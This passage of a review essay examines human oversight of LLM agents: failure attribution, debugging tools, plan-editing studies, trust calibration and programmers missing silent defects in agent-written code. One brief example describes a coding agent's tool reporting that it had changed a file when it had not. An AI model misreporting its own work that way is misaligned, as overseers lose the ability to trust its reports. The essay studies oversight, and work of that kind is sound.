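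VeriLA evaluates each agent separately, but developers often want to find the one step that made the run fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines this step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead defines it as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails.

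The decisive step can differ between these definitions. In the hospital case, the agent made its mistake at step 7, which is the decisive step under the first definition. But it could still have checked the name at step 8 or 9 and recovered, so failure became inevitable only later. Two people could therefore read the trace correctly and still name different steps.

In practice, experts disagree about which steps cause a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three hired experts with at least five years' experience in AI marked every step they thought helped cause failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. The work was also slow. Runs from a hand-built team of agents averaged 33 steps, and each run took an expert about 31 minutes.

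Many failures have several reasonable explanations, according to In and colleagues. One expert may think that an agent should have searched the web, while another accepts its decision to write code. The researchers argue that language models look worse than they are at locating errors because most tests accept only one step as the right answer. This is plausible, but when only one expert marks a step, that expert may also be wrong, or another may have overlooked an error. Comparing their opinions cannot show whether they disagree reasonably or one of them made a mistake.

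Automatic methods identify the agent responsible for a failure more reliably than the step that caused it. In one simple variant tested in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a language model identified the right agent in 53% of runs by hand-built teams but the right step in only 19%. Knowing which agent was responsible helps little if that agent acted twenty times. A developer can test a suspected step more directly by changing it and letting the agents continue, much as the crowd workers did with the captioning system.

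### Resetting and editing a run with AGDebugger

AGDebugger is a tool for correcting a team of agents partway through a run. Before building it, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers who had worked on such teams, as they report in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025). The developers saved all the agents' messages, often 50 to 100 or more, in one text file and read it after the run. To try a fix, they had to restart the run and wait for the agents to reach the same point. Even then the error might not recur, because a language model's output varies between runs. The developers wanted to pause a run, go back and change something.

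AGDebugger saves every agent's state before that agent processes a new message. A developer can restart from an earlier message, with or without editing it. The tool restores the agents' saved states, so the web agent, for example, returns to the page it had open. The new attempt becomes a separate branch, and the old one stays available. An overview shows each branch as a column of rectangles, one per message, with a line where it split off.

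A reset returns the browser to the same address and scroll position, but the page itself may have changed. It also cannot undo an action in the outside world, such as sending an email.

Fourteen people from Microsoft tried the tool on two failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of five agents. An orchestrator plans and gives instructions, while the others browse the web, read files, write code and run it. In the first run, which took 71 messages, the agents had to find how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 season had that year. In the second, which took 90 messages, they had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces within the country were farthest apart.

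In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors in both runs. Each used the full tool for one run and a reduced version, without resets or the overview, for the other. They knew the right answers and had 15 minutes per run. With the full tool, they read for about 10 minutes on average before they first edited a message. They described the errors equally well with both versions, though five of the six preferred the full one. So resets and branches did not measurably help people locate errors, although a study this small could easily miss a benefit.

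In the second part, eight other people had 30 minutes to steer one of the runs to its right answer. Epperson and colleagues gave them the list of errors from the first part, so they did not have to start by finding what was wrong. They made 24 edits of three kinds:

- Fourteen edits made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort the table by walks and read the first row.
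- Five simplified an instruction, for example by asking only for the player's name and leaving the at bats for later.
- Five changed the plan, for example by suggesting that the agents look for a Python library of baseball statistics.

Two of the eight people reached the right answer. Both had edited messages near the start of the run, one to change the plan and the other to simplify it. Epperson and colleagues suggest that early edits work better because the earlier messages all remain in the model's input and weaken the effect of a late edit. That makes sense, but two successes are too few to establish it.

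Everyone in the second part used AGDebugger, so the results don't show whether it raised the number of successes. Some participants might have done as well by restarting with a better request, or by resetting without an edit and getting a different outcome by chance. The agents had consistently failed both tasks before, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the study did not test how often the successful edits would work again. Participants were often unsure whether an edit had any effect. *InconLens* (2026) identifies this as a general gap in interactive debuggers, which examine single runs and give little help with differences between repeated runs of the same task.

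Participants in the study also did not improve the agents themselves. AGDebugger lets people change an agent's standing instructions or its model, but none of them did, apparently for fear of breaking something they did not understand. An edited message affects only the branch that contains it. The edit about sorting a baseball table might suggest a general rule, such as giving the web agent one concrete action at a time, but someone would have to write that rule into the system and try it on other tasks.

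*DoVer* (2025) describes such edits as often effective but manual and hard to scale, and proposes a program that makes a small change, reruns the task and measures progress. In an example from *CUADebug* (2026), an automatic debugger traced a failure to a misread screen at step 6 and guided a second attempt that completed the task. A future study of AGDebugger could also compare developers using the tool with programs like these, because half an hour of a developer's time is justified only if it achieves more than an automatic retry.

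### Debuggers compared with ordinary logs

Three studies compare a debugger with the records that developers would otherwise read. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) tests a debugger for coding agents that summarizes each event in one sentence and shows the code changes after each step. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a display that sorts a run into plans, the actions under each plan and the detailed operations under each action. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram.

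| Study | Participants | Measure | With the debugger | With ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and Pradel | 12, in two groups | Bugs identified | 6 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| | | Median score on questions about a run | 67% | 64% |
| Sheng and colleagues | 12, each using both | Mean number of failures reported | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| | | Mean confidence (1–5) | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Yan and colleagues | 20, each using both | Correct answers | 95% | 76% |
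| | | Mean time per question | 44.0 seconds | 99.7 seconds |

All the differences favour the debuggers, but some measures are more informative than others. Hutter and Pradel's bugs had known answers, and one bug shows why AgentStepper might help. A coding agent's tool reported that it had changed a file when it had not. Participants with AgentStepper could see that the code was unchanged, which was more useful here than the agent's account and very hard to find in the raw log.

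The paper reports a statistically significant difference for each of the two bugs, but the result for each was three of five people against one of six. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.24 for each bug and 0.07 for the two together, so a real benefit is quite possible but not established. The bugs were also in the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools, so the result may not carry over to failures caused by an agent's poor plan.

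Sheng and colleagues used failed Magentic-One runs but had no agreed list of the failures in them, so some of the additional failures that participants reported with DiLLS could have been false alarms. All three people who examined a run reported 58% of its failures with DiLLS, compared with 20% with the ordinary log. They may have understood the run better, or they may have agreed because they had all read the same labels, since DiLLS uses a language model to mark plans and actions as completed or failed. The rise in their confidence is ambiguous in the same way, as it was for people checking web agents.

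VibeTrace has the strongest result. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it, five with each display. Participants were faster and more accurate with VibeTrace, and both differences were statistically significant. However, each question came with only part of a session and a short list of possible answers. A developer facing 90 messages has to decide what to ask, and participants in the AGDebugger study spent most of their time deciding this.

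None of these three comparisons required people to repair the run, so they provide evidence about locating errors and understanding what happened, but not about whether AGDebugger's resets and edits help.

### Whether a correction helps later runs

Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAgen*, came closer to testing lasting changes. They gave eight people two badly configured teams of agents, one for designing a web page and one for academic writing, and asked them to revise the configuration files. XAgen shows the team as a flowchart and has a language model judge each output. Participants worked once with XAgen and once with raw logs and a commercial monitoring tool, and they rated XAgen higher on understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction.

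The study did not measure how quickly people found errors or whether their corrections worked, and the 20-minute sessions were too short for repeated attempts. Some participants also copied the judge's explanations into their new instructions, so if the results had improved, it would have been hard to tell how much the participants had contributed.

When a person using VibeTrace returns to an earlier step and redirects the run, a language model compares the two branches and writes a reusable instruction, called a skill. One participant's agent had built a meal-suggestion app in a visual style he did not want. He went back to the point before it started building and told it to agree on the design with him first. VibeTrace then saved a skill instructing the agent to settle the design before building an interface.

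To test this mechanism, Yan and colleagues let an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash collect skills from 30 software problems and then try 20 new ones, five times each. It solved 65% of the new problems both without skills and with skills drawn only from its own traces, and 68% with skills that also drew on feedback. Chance could easily produce a difference of three successes in 100 attempts. The average cost per task fell by 15.5%.

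That feedback came from a program rather than a person. The program checked each attempt against the benchmark's tests and, if the attempt failed, added the same general advice to find the root cause and make a minimal fix. A developer could give much more specific advice, but could also misdiagnose the problem and save a harmful skill. Eight experienced users tried the real version and rated it highly, but they had no other tool to compare it with and did not repeat the benchmark test. It is therefore still unknown whether corrections by people make an agent more successful on new tasks.

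## Whether changing an agent's plan or steps gives users the right amount of trust

The developers who used AGDebugger were repairing runs that had already failed. An agent can also show its plan before it starts and ask for approval at each step, so that ordinary users can fix mistakes before they do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) expected that people who edited a plan or controlled each step would also look at the agent's work more critically, and so would know better when to trust it. They tested both ideas with 248 crowd workers and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo.

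### Who edits the plan and who controls the steps

The agent handled six everyday requests in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. For each request it wrote a numbered plan, then turned each main step into one action, such as a search or a purchase. The researchers chose the tasks so that three of the initial plans were correct and three were faulty.

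Each participant was in one of four groups. The first group accepted the agent's plan and its execution without changes. The second could add, delete, rewrite or split steps in the plan, but the agent then carried it out alone. The third had to accept the plan but controlled its execution. Before each action, they could approve it, give feedback in words or specify a different action, and afterwards they could ask the agent to try again. The fourth group could both edit the plan and control its execution.

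The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole request with all the necessary details, and 2 if it covered the request but broke the agent's format rules. Execution accuracy was the share of tasks that ended with the correct result, ignoring harmless extra actions such as an unneeded flight search. A questionnaire at the end measured subjective trust.

For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later to whether they trusted the execution. Trust in the plan counted as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. Trust in the execution counted as calibrated if they trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

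### A currency exchange with a missing transaction

In one task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan had two main steps, which were to log in to the account and to exchange the currency. The second step had separate sub-steps for the purchase and the sale, each with the right amount and a confirmation at the end.

The plan included everything the user had asked for. But the agent could take only one action per main step, so it logged in, bought the euros and stopped. The user had to split the second step in two to prevent this. The tutorial had covered the format rules, and the editing screen had a button for splitting steps.

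Among people who could not edit this plan, 89% of those who left everything to the agent and 80% of those who controlled the steps trusted it. All of them got a wrong result, but 52% of the first group and 56% of the second still trusted the outcome after the run. Controlling the steps did not help because people could change an action but not add a missing one. Of the 121 people who could edit the plan, only about 14 completed both transactions.

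The plan correctly described what the user wanted, and only someone who remembered how this agent turned text into actions could see the flaw. The task therefore provides little evidence about whether people can spot a bad financial decision. It does show that a user cannot judge a plan without knowing what the agent will do with it. He et al. suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing. Here, the user would have seen a purchase and no sale.

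### What users repaired and what they damaged

| | Agent does everything | User controls steps | User edits plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 63 | 64 | 61 | 60 |
| Mean plan quality (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results, all tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Correct results, currency exchange | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Correct results, alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
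| Correct results, trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

People who changed both the agent's plan and its steps got correct results most often, but only two percentage points more often than the agent working alone. The researchers paid that group for 10 minutes beyond the estimated 30-minute session.

Editing made plans worse overall, and the drop was statistically significant. The currency plan was the only faulty one that improved on average, while all three correct plans got worse. In the alarm task, the agent's original plan was right and almost always worked, but results were significantly worse among people who could change it. Participants deleted steps 394 times, more often than they added steps (183) or split them (126), which may partly explain the decline. The study left out four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, so it may understate the harm from editing.

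Controlling the steps helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could intervene got the right result significantly more often, but more than three quarters of them still got the wrong one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* concludes that involving users in execution has more consistent benefits than involving them in planning. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, builds on this to recommend that in many critical systems the agent should plan automatically and the user should supervise execution. The averages give this rule little support. When users controlled the steps of an automatic plan, 53% of results were correct, compared with 54% when they did nothing. The gain of 17 percentage points on the trip task was smaller than the combined losses on four other tasks.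 The rule makes more sense for agents that plan well but often choose badly between options.

Involvement also had drawbacks for users. Editing the plan significantly affected ratings of mental demand, time pressure and frustration, controlling the steps affected ratings of effort, and people who did both had the heaviest load. People were also less confident in whichever stage they had worked on. An agent that asked for approval only at certain points would make less work for users. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that whether an action could be undone mattered more than how high the stakes were. It proposes an experiment to test whether different levels of confirmation prompts improve the match between trust and performance.

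Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, are more optimistic about involving people step by step. In an early study with eight people, five were reluctant to edit a step because they could not predict how the edit would affect later steps. The team then built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses when it changes data or makes a decision that affects later steps. It shows the formula and the cells involved, and if an edit affects later work, it creates a new branch so that the user can compare both versions. Sabouri and colleagues report that the 16 people in their main study caught errors they would have missed in a finished spreadsheet and felt like co-authors of the result. PISTA's users could see the consequences of an edit, but people editing the currency plan could not, so the two studies may not conflict. Feeling like a co-author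 is weak evidence of good oversight, because it could also make someone less willing to doubt the result.

### Trust in good and faulty plans

Calibrated trust in the plan was 51% when the agent did everything and 50% in each of the other groups. Since half of the original plans were correct, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 50%.

We calculate that the two groups that could not edit trusted 87% of the faulty plans and 87% of the correct ones. Their catch rate and false alarm rate, as defined earlier for reviewers, were therefore both about 13%, so their sensitivity was close to zero. They tended to trust the agent almost regardless of the plan's quality.

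He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure misled people. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also saw people accept a web agent's wrong answer because its process looked reasonable.

The way calibration was measured also explains part of the problem. Users were asked whether the plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers scored the answers against their own rating of the plan. The credit card plan received a 3 because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet 78% of the fully automatic runs ended correctly, so users who expected it to work were usually right but counted as miscalibrated. Users who expected the plan for Japan to work counted as calibrated because it had received a 5, even though only 6% of those runs succeeded.

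Trust in the execution is a fairer test because the researchers compared it with the actual result. When the agent did everything, people's trust was calibrated in 66% of cases, somewhat better than the 54% they would have scored by trusting every result. People who controlled the steps scored 65%, so the extra control did not help them recognise a wrong result. The groups that edited plans scored 64% and 65%, after the researchers removed cases in which editing had made the plan worse.

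### Deciding on each part of a claim

Perhaps people need to do some of the reasoning themselves, rather than approve what the agent has done. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), which has the same lead author as *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 233 crowd workers who checked facts. They worked with an AI system in which GPT-3.5 split a claim into three smaller claims and an older model, flan-t5-xl, checked each one against passages from Wikipedia. For example, the system split a claim about a trade agreement into the claims that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend trade rules to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization had joined it.

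Participants judged ten claims, first alone and then after seeing the AI's verdict, which was right for seven of the ten. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw the smaller claims and the AI's answer to each. A third group had to judge each smaller claim from the passages before seeing any of the AI's answers. The fourth group did the same and also rated how useful each passage was. The accuracy figures below for right and wrong advice are averages calculated from the results for each claim.

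| | Verdict only | AI's steps shown | User judges each part first | User also rates passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all claims | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 86% | 86% | 80% | 74% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 34% | 24% | 34% | 32% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 80% | 83% | 75% | 72% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

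Showing the AI's steps increased over-reliance. Relative self-reliance fell from 0.73 to 0.47 because people more often replaced a correct first answer with the AI's wrong one. Relative self-reliance was 0.65 when people judged each part themselves before seeing the steps. If a system shows the AI's reasoning, asking users for their own judgment first may help.

The paper also presents the step-by-step method, on weak evidence, as better than a single verdict when the AI's advice is misleading. The method raised accuracy from 9% to 26% on a claim about a moth and from 59% to 63% on a claim about a group of emigrants, but lowered it from 33% to 15% on a claim about a luxury travel company. Average accuracy over the three claims was the same with both methods. When the AI was right, people using the step-by-step method did worse than those who saw only a verdict, because their own mistakes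 on the smaller claims led them to reject good advice. Rating the passages was meant to make people more careful, but it increased their mental load and lowered accuracy further.

The half of participants who judged the smaller claims more accurately reached 70% accuracy on the full claims, compared with 58% for the other half. They may have gained more from the method, or they may just have been better fact-checkers. Their accuracy only matched the AI's own 70%.

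### Giving feedback to a system that never changes

Correcting a system may change users' opinion of it, whether or not the system improves. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied this in three experiments with simple classifiers whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some participants believed their feedback was updating the system between rounds, but it never did.

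In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that drew boxes around human faces in photographs. Some only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes. Over three rounds, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy fell. Those who corrected the boxes thought the system had deteriorated more. Believing the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

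The next two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that influenced it most. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also chose better words. This time, participants' estimates of the system's accuracy rose over the rounds, and the type of feedback made no significant difference.

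Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to how subjective the tasks are. A face is either in the box or not, so correcting the box draws attention to an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which words best identify a history passage, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system to think as they do.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments did not vary subjectivity alone. The text system also explained its decisions, which the image system barely did. Accuracy estimates rose even among people who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the system was learning, so a feeling of teaching it cannot fully explain the rise. The claim that objective corrections lower trust is also stronger than the new data support. An earlier study by the same team found such an effect, but the first of the new experiments found no significant difference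 in trust ratings or accuracy estimates between the two kinds of feedback.

The mistaken impressions of change are better established, because the researchers kept only participants who had identified at least 75% of the system's errors and at least 75% of its correct results. These participants could recognise individual mistakes but still believed that a system with constant accuracy was getting better or worse.

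### Why a trust rating is not a quality score

These experiments give several reasons not to assume that whichever version of an agent scores higher on a trust questionnaire is the better one.

Trust ratings can stay the same when users' behaviour changes. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, the four groups differed significantly in accuracy and in how often they agreed with the AI, but not in their trust ratings. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, user involvement changed plan quality, confidence and workload but had no significant effect on subjective trust.

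Trust ratings also depend heavily on who gives them. In both studies, people's general tendency to trust automation correlated at about 0.7 with their trust in the system. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, that tendency had almost no correlation with execution accuracy (0.01). Fact-checkers with a greater tendency to trust were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong. A company that tested its new version on more trusting people could therefore get higher trust ratings for reasons unrelated to the agent.

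Users can come to trust a system more while checking its work less carefully. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a research lab to repair plans for a team of agents, sometimes with tools that used a language model to merge or split steps. Participants rated their trust in language models at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in these tools at 5.5 afterwards. The paper treats this as growing trust, although the two questions asked about different things. The researchers also saw people check intermediate results early in the session and later accept plausible ones without checking. Participants produced correct answers slightly less often with the full set of tools (64%) than with a basic version (71%).

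More basically, we can't tell whether a trust rating is right until we know how good the work is. High trust is appropriate for the alarm plan but harmful for the currency plan. Calibrated trust is a better outcome measure because it accounts for the quality of the work, but like a count of correct verdicts, it doesn't show whether people trusted too much or too little.

### Which results depend on old models

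GPT-3.5-turbo and flan-t5-xl are obsolete, and the results of *Plan-Then-Execute* depend heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo's mistakes. Even with a plan rated 5, about a third of the runs failed. In nearly half of those failures, the agent could not produce a valid action. A current agent would rarely fail this way. One that could take several actions per step would also carry out both currency transactions from the original plan.

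*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* indicates how quickly planning has improved. For the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini wrote 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini wrote 5.

Routine editing is harder to justify when faulty plans are this rare. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, letting people edit the plan before an automatic run raised success by 10 percentage points on the currency task but lowered it by 6 on the flight task, which had a correct plan. If those effects held and only one plan in forty was faulty, editing would do far more harm than good. The effects might change, though, since people may leave better plans alone.

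People's inability to tell good plans from faulty ones depends less directly on the error rate, but it needs retesting because newer models also make different mistakes. Newer models produce so few faulty plans that the test would need to deliberately add more.

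## Missing hidden defects in a coding agent's work

An agent with a sound plan can still write faulty code. Programmers guard against this with automated tests, but a test finds a mistake only if its input triggers that mistake. *Looks Fine to Me*, from October 2026, examines what people do when an agent's code passes its tests but is still wrong. Thirty-six people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Twenty-three rated themselves as intermediate Python programmers, six as beginners and seven as advanced.

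The paper does not name the model behind the agent. This matters less than usual because the researchers chose which tasks would start with faulty code and what the fault would be.

### Silent defects and visible failures

For each task, the agent wrote one function directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reopen the requirements and ask the agent questions. They could submit the code only after it passed a set of ready-made tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functionality.

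The agent's first version of the code came in three conditions:

- **No defect:** the code was correct and passed the tests.
- **Silent defect:** the code broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input, but still passed the tests.
- **Visible failure:** the code failed the tests, and a comment pointed out the problem.

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks each. In each round, they worked under each condition once, in an order that varied between participants. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done.

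The researchers measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how well participants thought they had checked the agent's work. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked and how confident they were that the code met every requirement. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as inspecting the code, running extra tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The first two measures cannot replace the third, because someone can feel careful and run many tests but still miss the defect.

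### The missing refund

In the billing task, the function had to work out a total for each member from a list of charges. Approved charges count towards the total, cancelled charges do not, and refunds must be subtracted. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. Suppose a participant tries three tests on a member with an approved charge of $40:

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
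|---|---|---|
| $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge | $40 | $40 |
| $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Testing the charge alone doesn't show whether the code handles refunds correctly. Rerunning the example supplied with the task can also miss the defect, because faulty code may already get that example right. Adding a cancelled charge tests a real requirement, but the code meets it. Only a refund exposes the defect. A refund of any size would do, but if it equals the charge, the tester can see without arithmetic that the answer should be zero.

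Nine of the 12 people who had this defect fixed it. In another task, where the function had to merge overlapping class times in the same room, only one of 12 fixed the defect. The agent's code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began. Refunds are obvious to test in a billing program, but testing back-to-back classes takes more thought.

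The success rates for the six defects ranged from 8% to 75%, while mean confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5. People spent longer on the class times than on billing (8.7 minutes against 6.1), so haste alone doesn't explain the lower success rate on the class times. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, even if those defects resemble real ones.

### From checking to fixing

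One silent-defect case had no usable record, leaving 71 cases. The researchers used participants' messages, test inputs and edits to work out how far each person got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
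| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path, at least one of them by reading and editing the code directly. In total, they fixed 28 defects and left 43 unfixed.

People relied on the required tests alone in only six of the 43 failures. In 23, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In five, they tested for a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

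Nearly all participants were already checking the agent's work, so telling them to check more would have missed the main problem. They mostly needed to work out what could be wrong. One participant did this by noticing that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, then tested it and saw the code fail. Another pasted the instructions into the agent and asked it to handle edge cases, which left the choice of cases to the agent. The researchers suggest that future tools could highlight requirements that no test has covered, but they did not build or test such a tool.

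The stages are less certain than the final outcomes. One researcher classified all the messages and test inputs. A second independently classified 24% of them and agreed with the first 75% of the time. People can also consider a risk without typing anything, so the logs may undercount the people who thought about the right risk.

The paper's "catch rate" is the share of defects that people fixed, 39%. People recognised 32 of the 71 defects (45%), including two that they fixed another way. The paper gives no false alarm rate for the 72 cases with correct code, so the people who found more defects may just have been more suspicious.

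Silent defects also occur outside the laboratory. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of people who build software with AI, describes faults in programs that had worked when demonstrated. They included outdated packages, a mismatch between a program's interface and its server, and a fix that silently turned off the checks on users' input. Only participants who had set aside time to read the code caught these faults.

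### Confidence, time and sensors

Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained. In the first round, mean confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not. In the second, it was 4.22 and 3.94. The programmers' confidence was therefore of very little help in deciding which code to check again.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful. They averaged 4.14 when people fixed the defect and 3.49 when they did not. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent defects and missed the other, and they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative, because people use the scale differently. Participants gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding a defect may have made them feel thorough. If so, the rating would be a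 poor warning sign for someone who had found nothing.

The data on time spent have a similar problem. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing and retesting the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have helped people find the defects they missed.

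People who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it). The researchers think these people may have been reading and reasoning. If so, measuring attention by clicks and keystrokes could misclassify careful reviewers as idle.

The more elaborate sensors, glasses that tracked gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, added little. Across all silent-defect cases, people who fixed the defect rested their eyes on fewer points per minute than people who missed it (147 against 167). But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other rested their eyes on about seven more points per minute when they succeeded. No heart or breathing measure reliably separated successes from failures. These signals mainly showed arousal falling during the session, probably because people were getting used to the study.

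### The second round and the effect of a visible failure

The share of silent defects that people fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checking, but their checks were more often useful. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvements in recognising and fixing defects were statistically significant, but those in checking a relevant risk and producing revealing evidence were not. The evidence that people learned to choose better tests is therefore weaker.

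Seeing the first-round results may have caused the gain. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks, learned that one had failed, and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice could also explain the gain, and the study had no group that continued without seeing results. Even with this feedback, people's confidence did not become a better guide to their success. In ordinary work, a programmer may not hear about a missed defect for months, if at all.

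The researchers also tested whether a visible failure made people more careful on the next task. When a silent defect immediately followed a visible failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. One success may be enough to make people less careful again.

The result is only suggestive. The 11 cases came from six people, so a few weaker programmers could have produced the low figure. One more fixed defect in that group would also have raised the p-value from a Fisher's exact test to about 0.14, and the paper's own counts are inconsistent by one case. Its overall success rate of 40% after a visible failure implies 14 of 35 cases, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13.

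The size of the supposed boost is also in doubt. People fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure, not far below the 50% they fixed immediately after one. The 1 in 11 figure stands out more, and it remained unusual after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. They still say the comparison may be underpowered and call for larger studies that directly vary the timing of warnings.

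### Judging assertions that a model wrote

Some researchers hope to make code review easier by having a model summarise what the code should do as short assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. For example, one might check that a list of results is in order. Programmers could review a few assertions instead of a whole program, but only if they can tell good assertions from bad ones.

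In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to each judge ten assertions about short functions. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had written the assertions, and the programmers assumed that the functions themselves were correct.

Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Pooling the judgments gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, which is weak but better than guessing, and a criterion of about 0.33, which indicates a bias towards acceptance.

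The hardest error to spot resembled the billing defect. It was in an assertion for a function that returned the elements two lists shared, listing each one once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates, so it failed on correct output whenever the first list contained a shared element twice, but it worked for lists without repeats. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% accepted the correct one for the same function.

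Participants' confidence again did not indicate whether their judgments were correct. It averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 whether the assertion was right or wrong, and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation.

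This experiment gives cleaner evidence about time because nobody had to repair anything. People took an average of 123 seconds when they rejected an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. They took about the same time on correct assertions whether they accepted or rejected them. Finding an error seems to take extra effort, although people who already suspected one may have spent longer confirming it.

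Kaufman and Murali also asked ten other programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through a counterexample. In 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the counterexample to confirm it. They often began by comparing the parts of the assertion with the description of the function. This helps people notice a missing condition, but it is less useful when every condition is present and the logic is faulty. People who never become suspicious may therefore never try a counterexample that would show them the assertion is wrong.

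The two studies had different results on whether programming skill helps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents did not predict success in that study. Kaufman and Murali found no link between accuracy and programming experience, Python skill or use of language models. The difference may be because fixing a program requires more knowledge of Python than judging one line.

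### Verification load and fatigue

Verification load is the work of checking and repairing what an assistant has written. Fan, Liu and colleagues measured it in a 2026 experiment with 60 people and three Python tasks. According to *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of the experiment, they compared suggestions inside the editor, a chat window, a structured form of prompting and no AI. All three kinds of help used the same model, so differences between them came from the interface.

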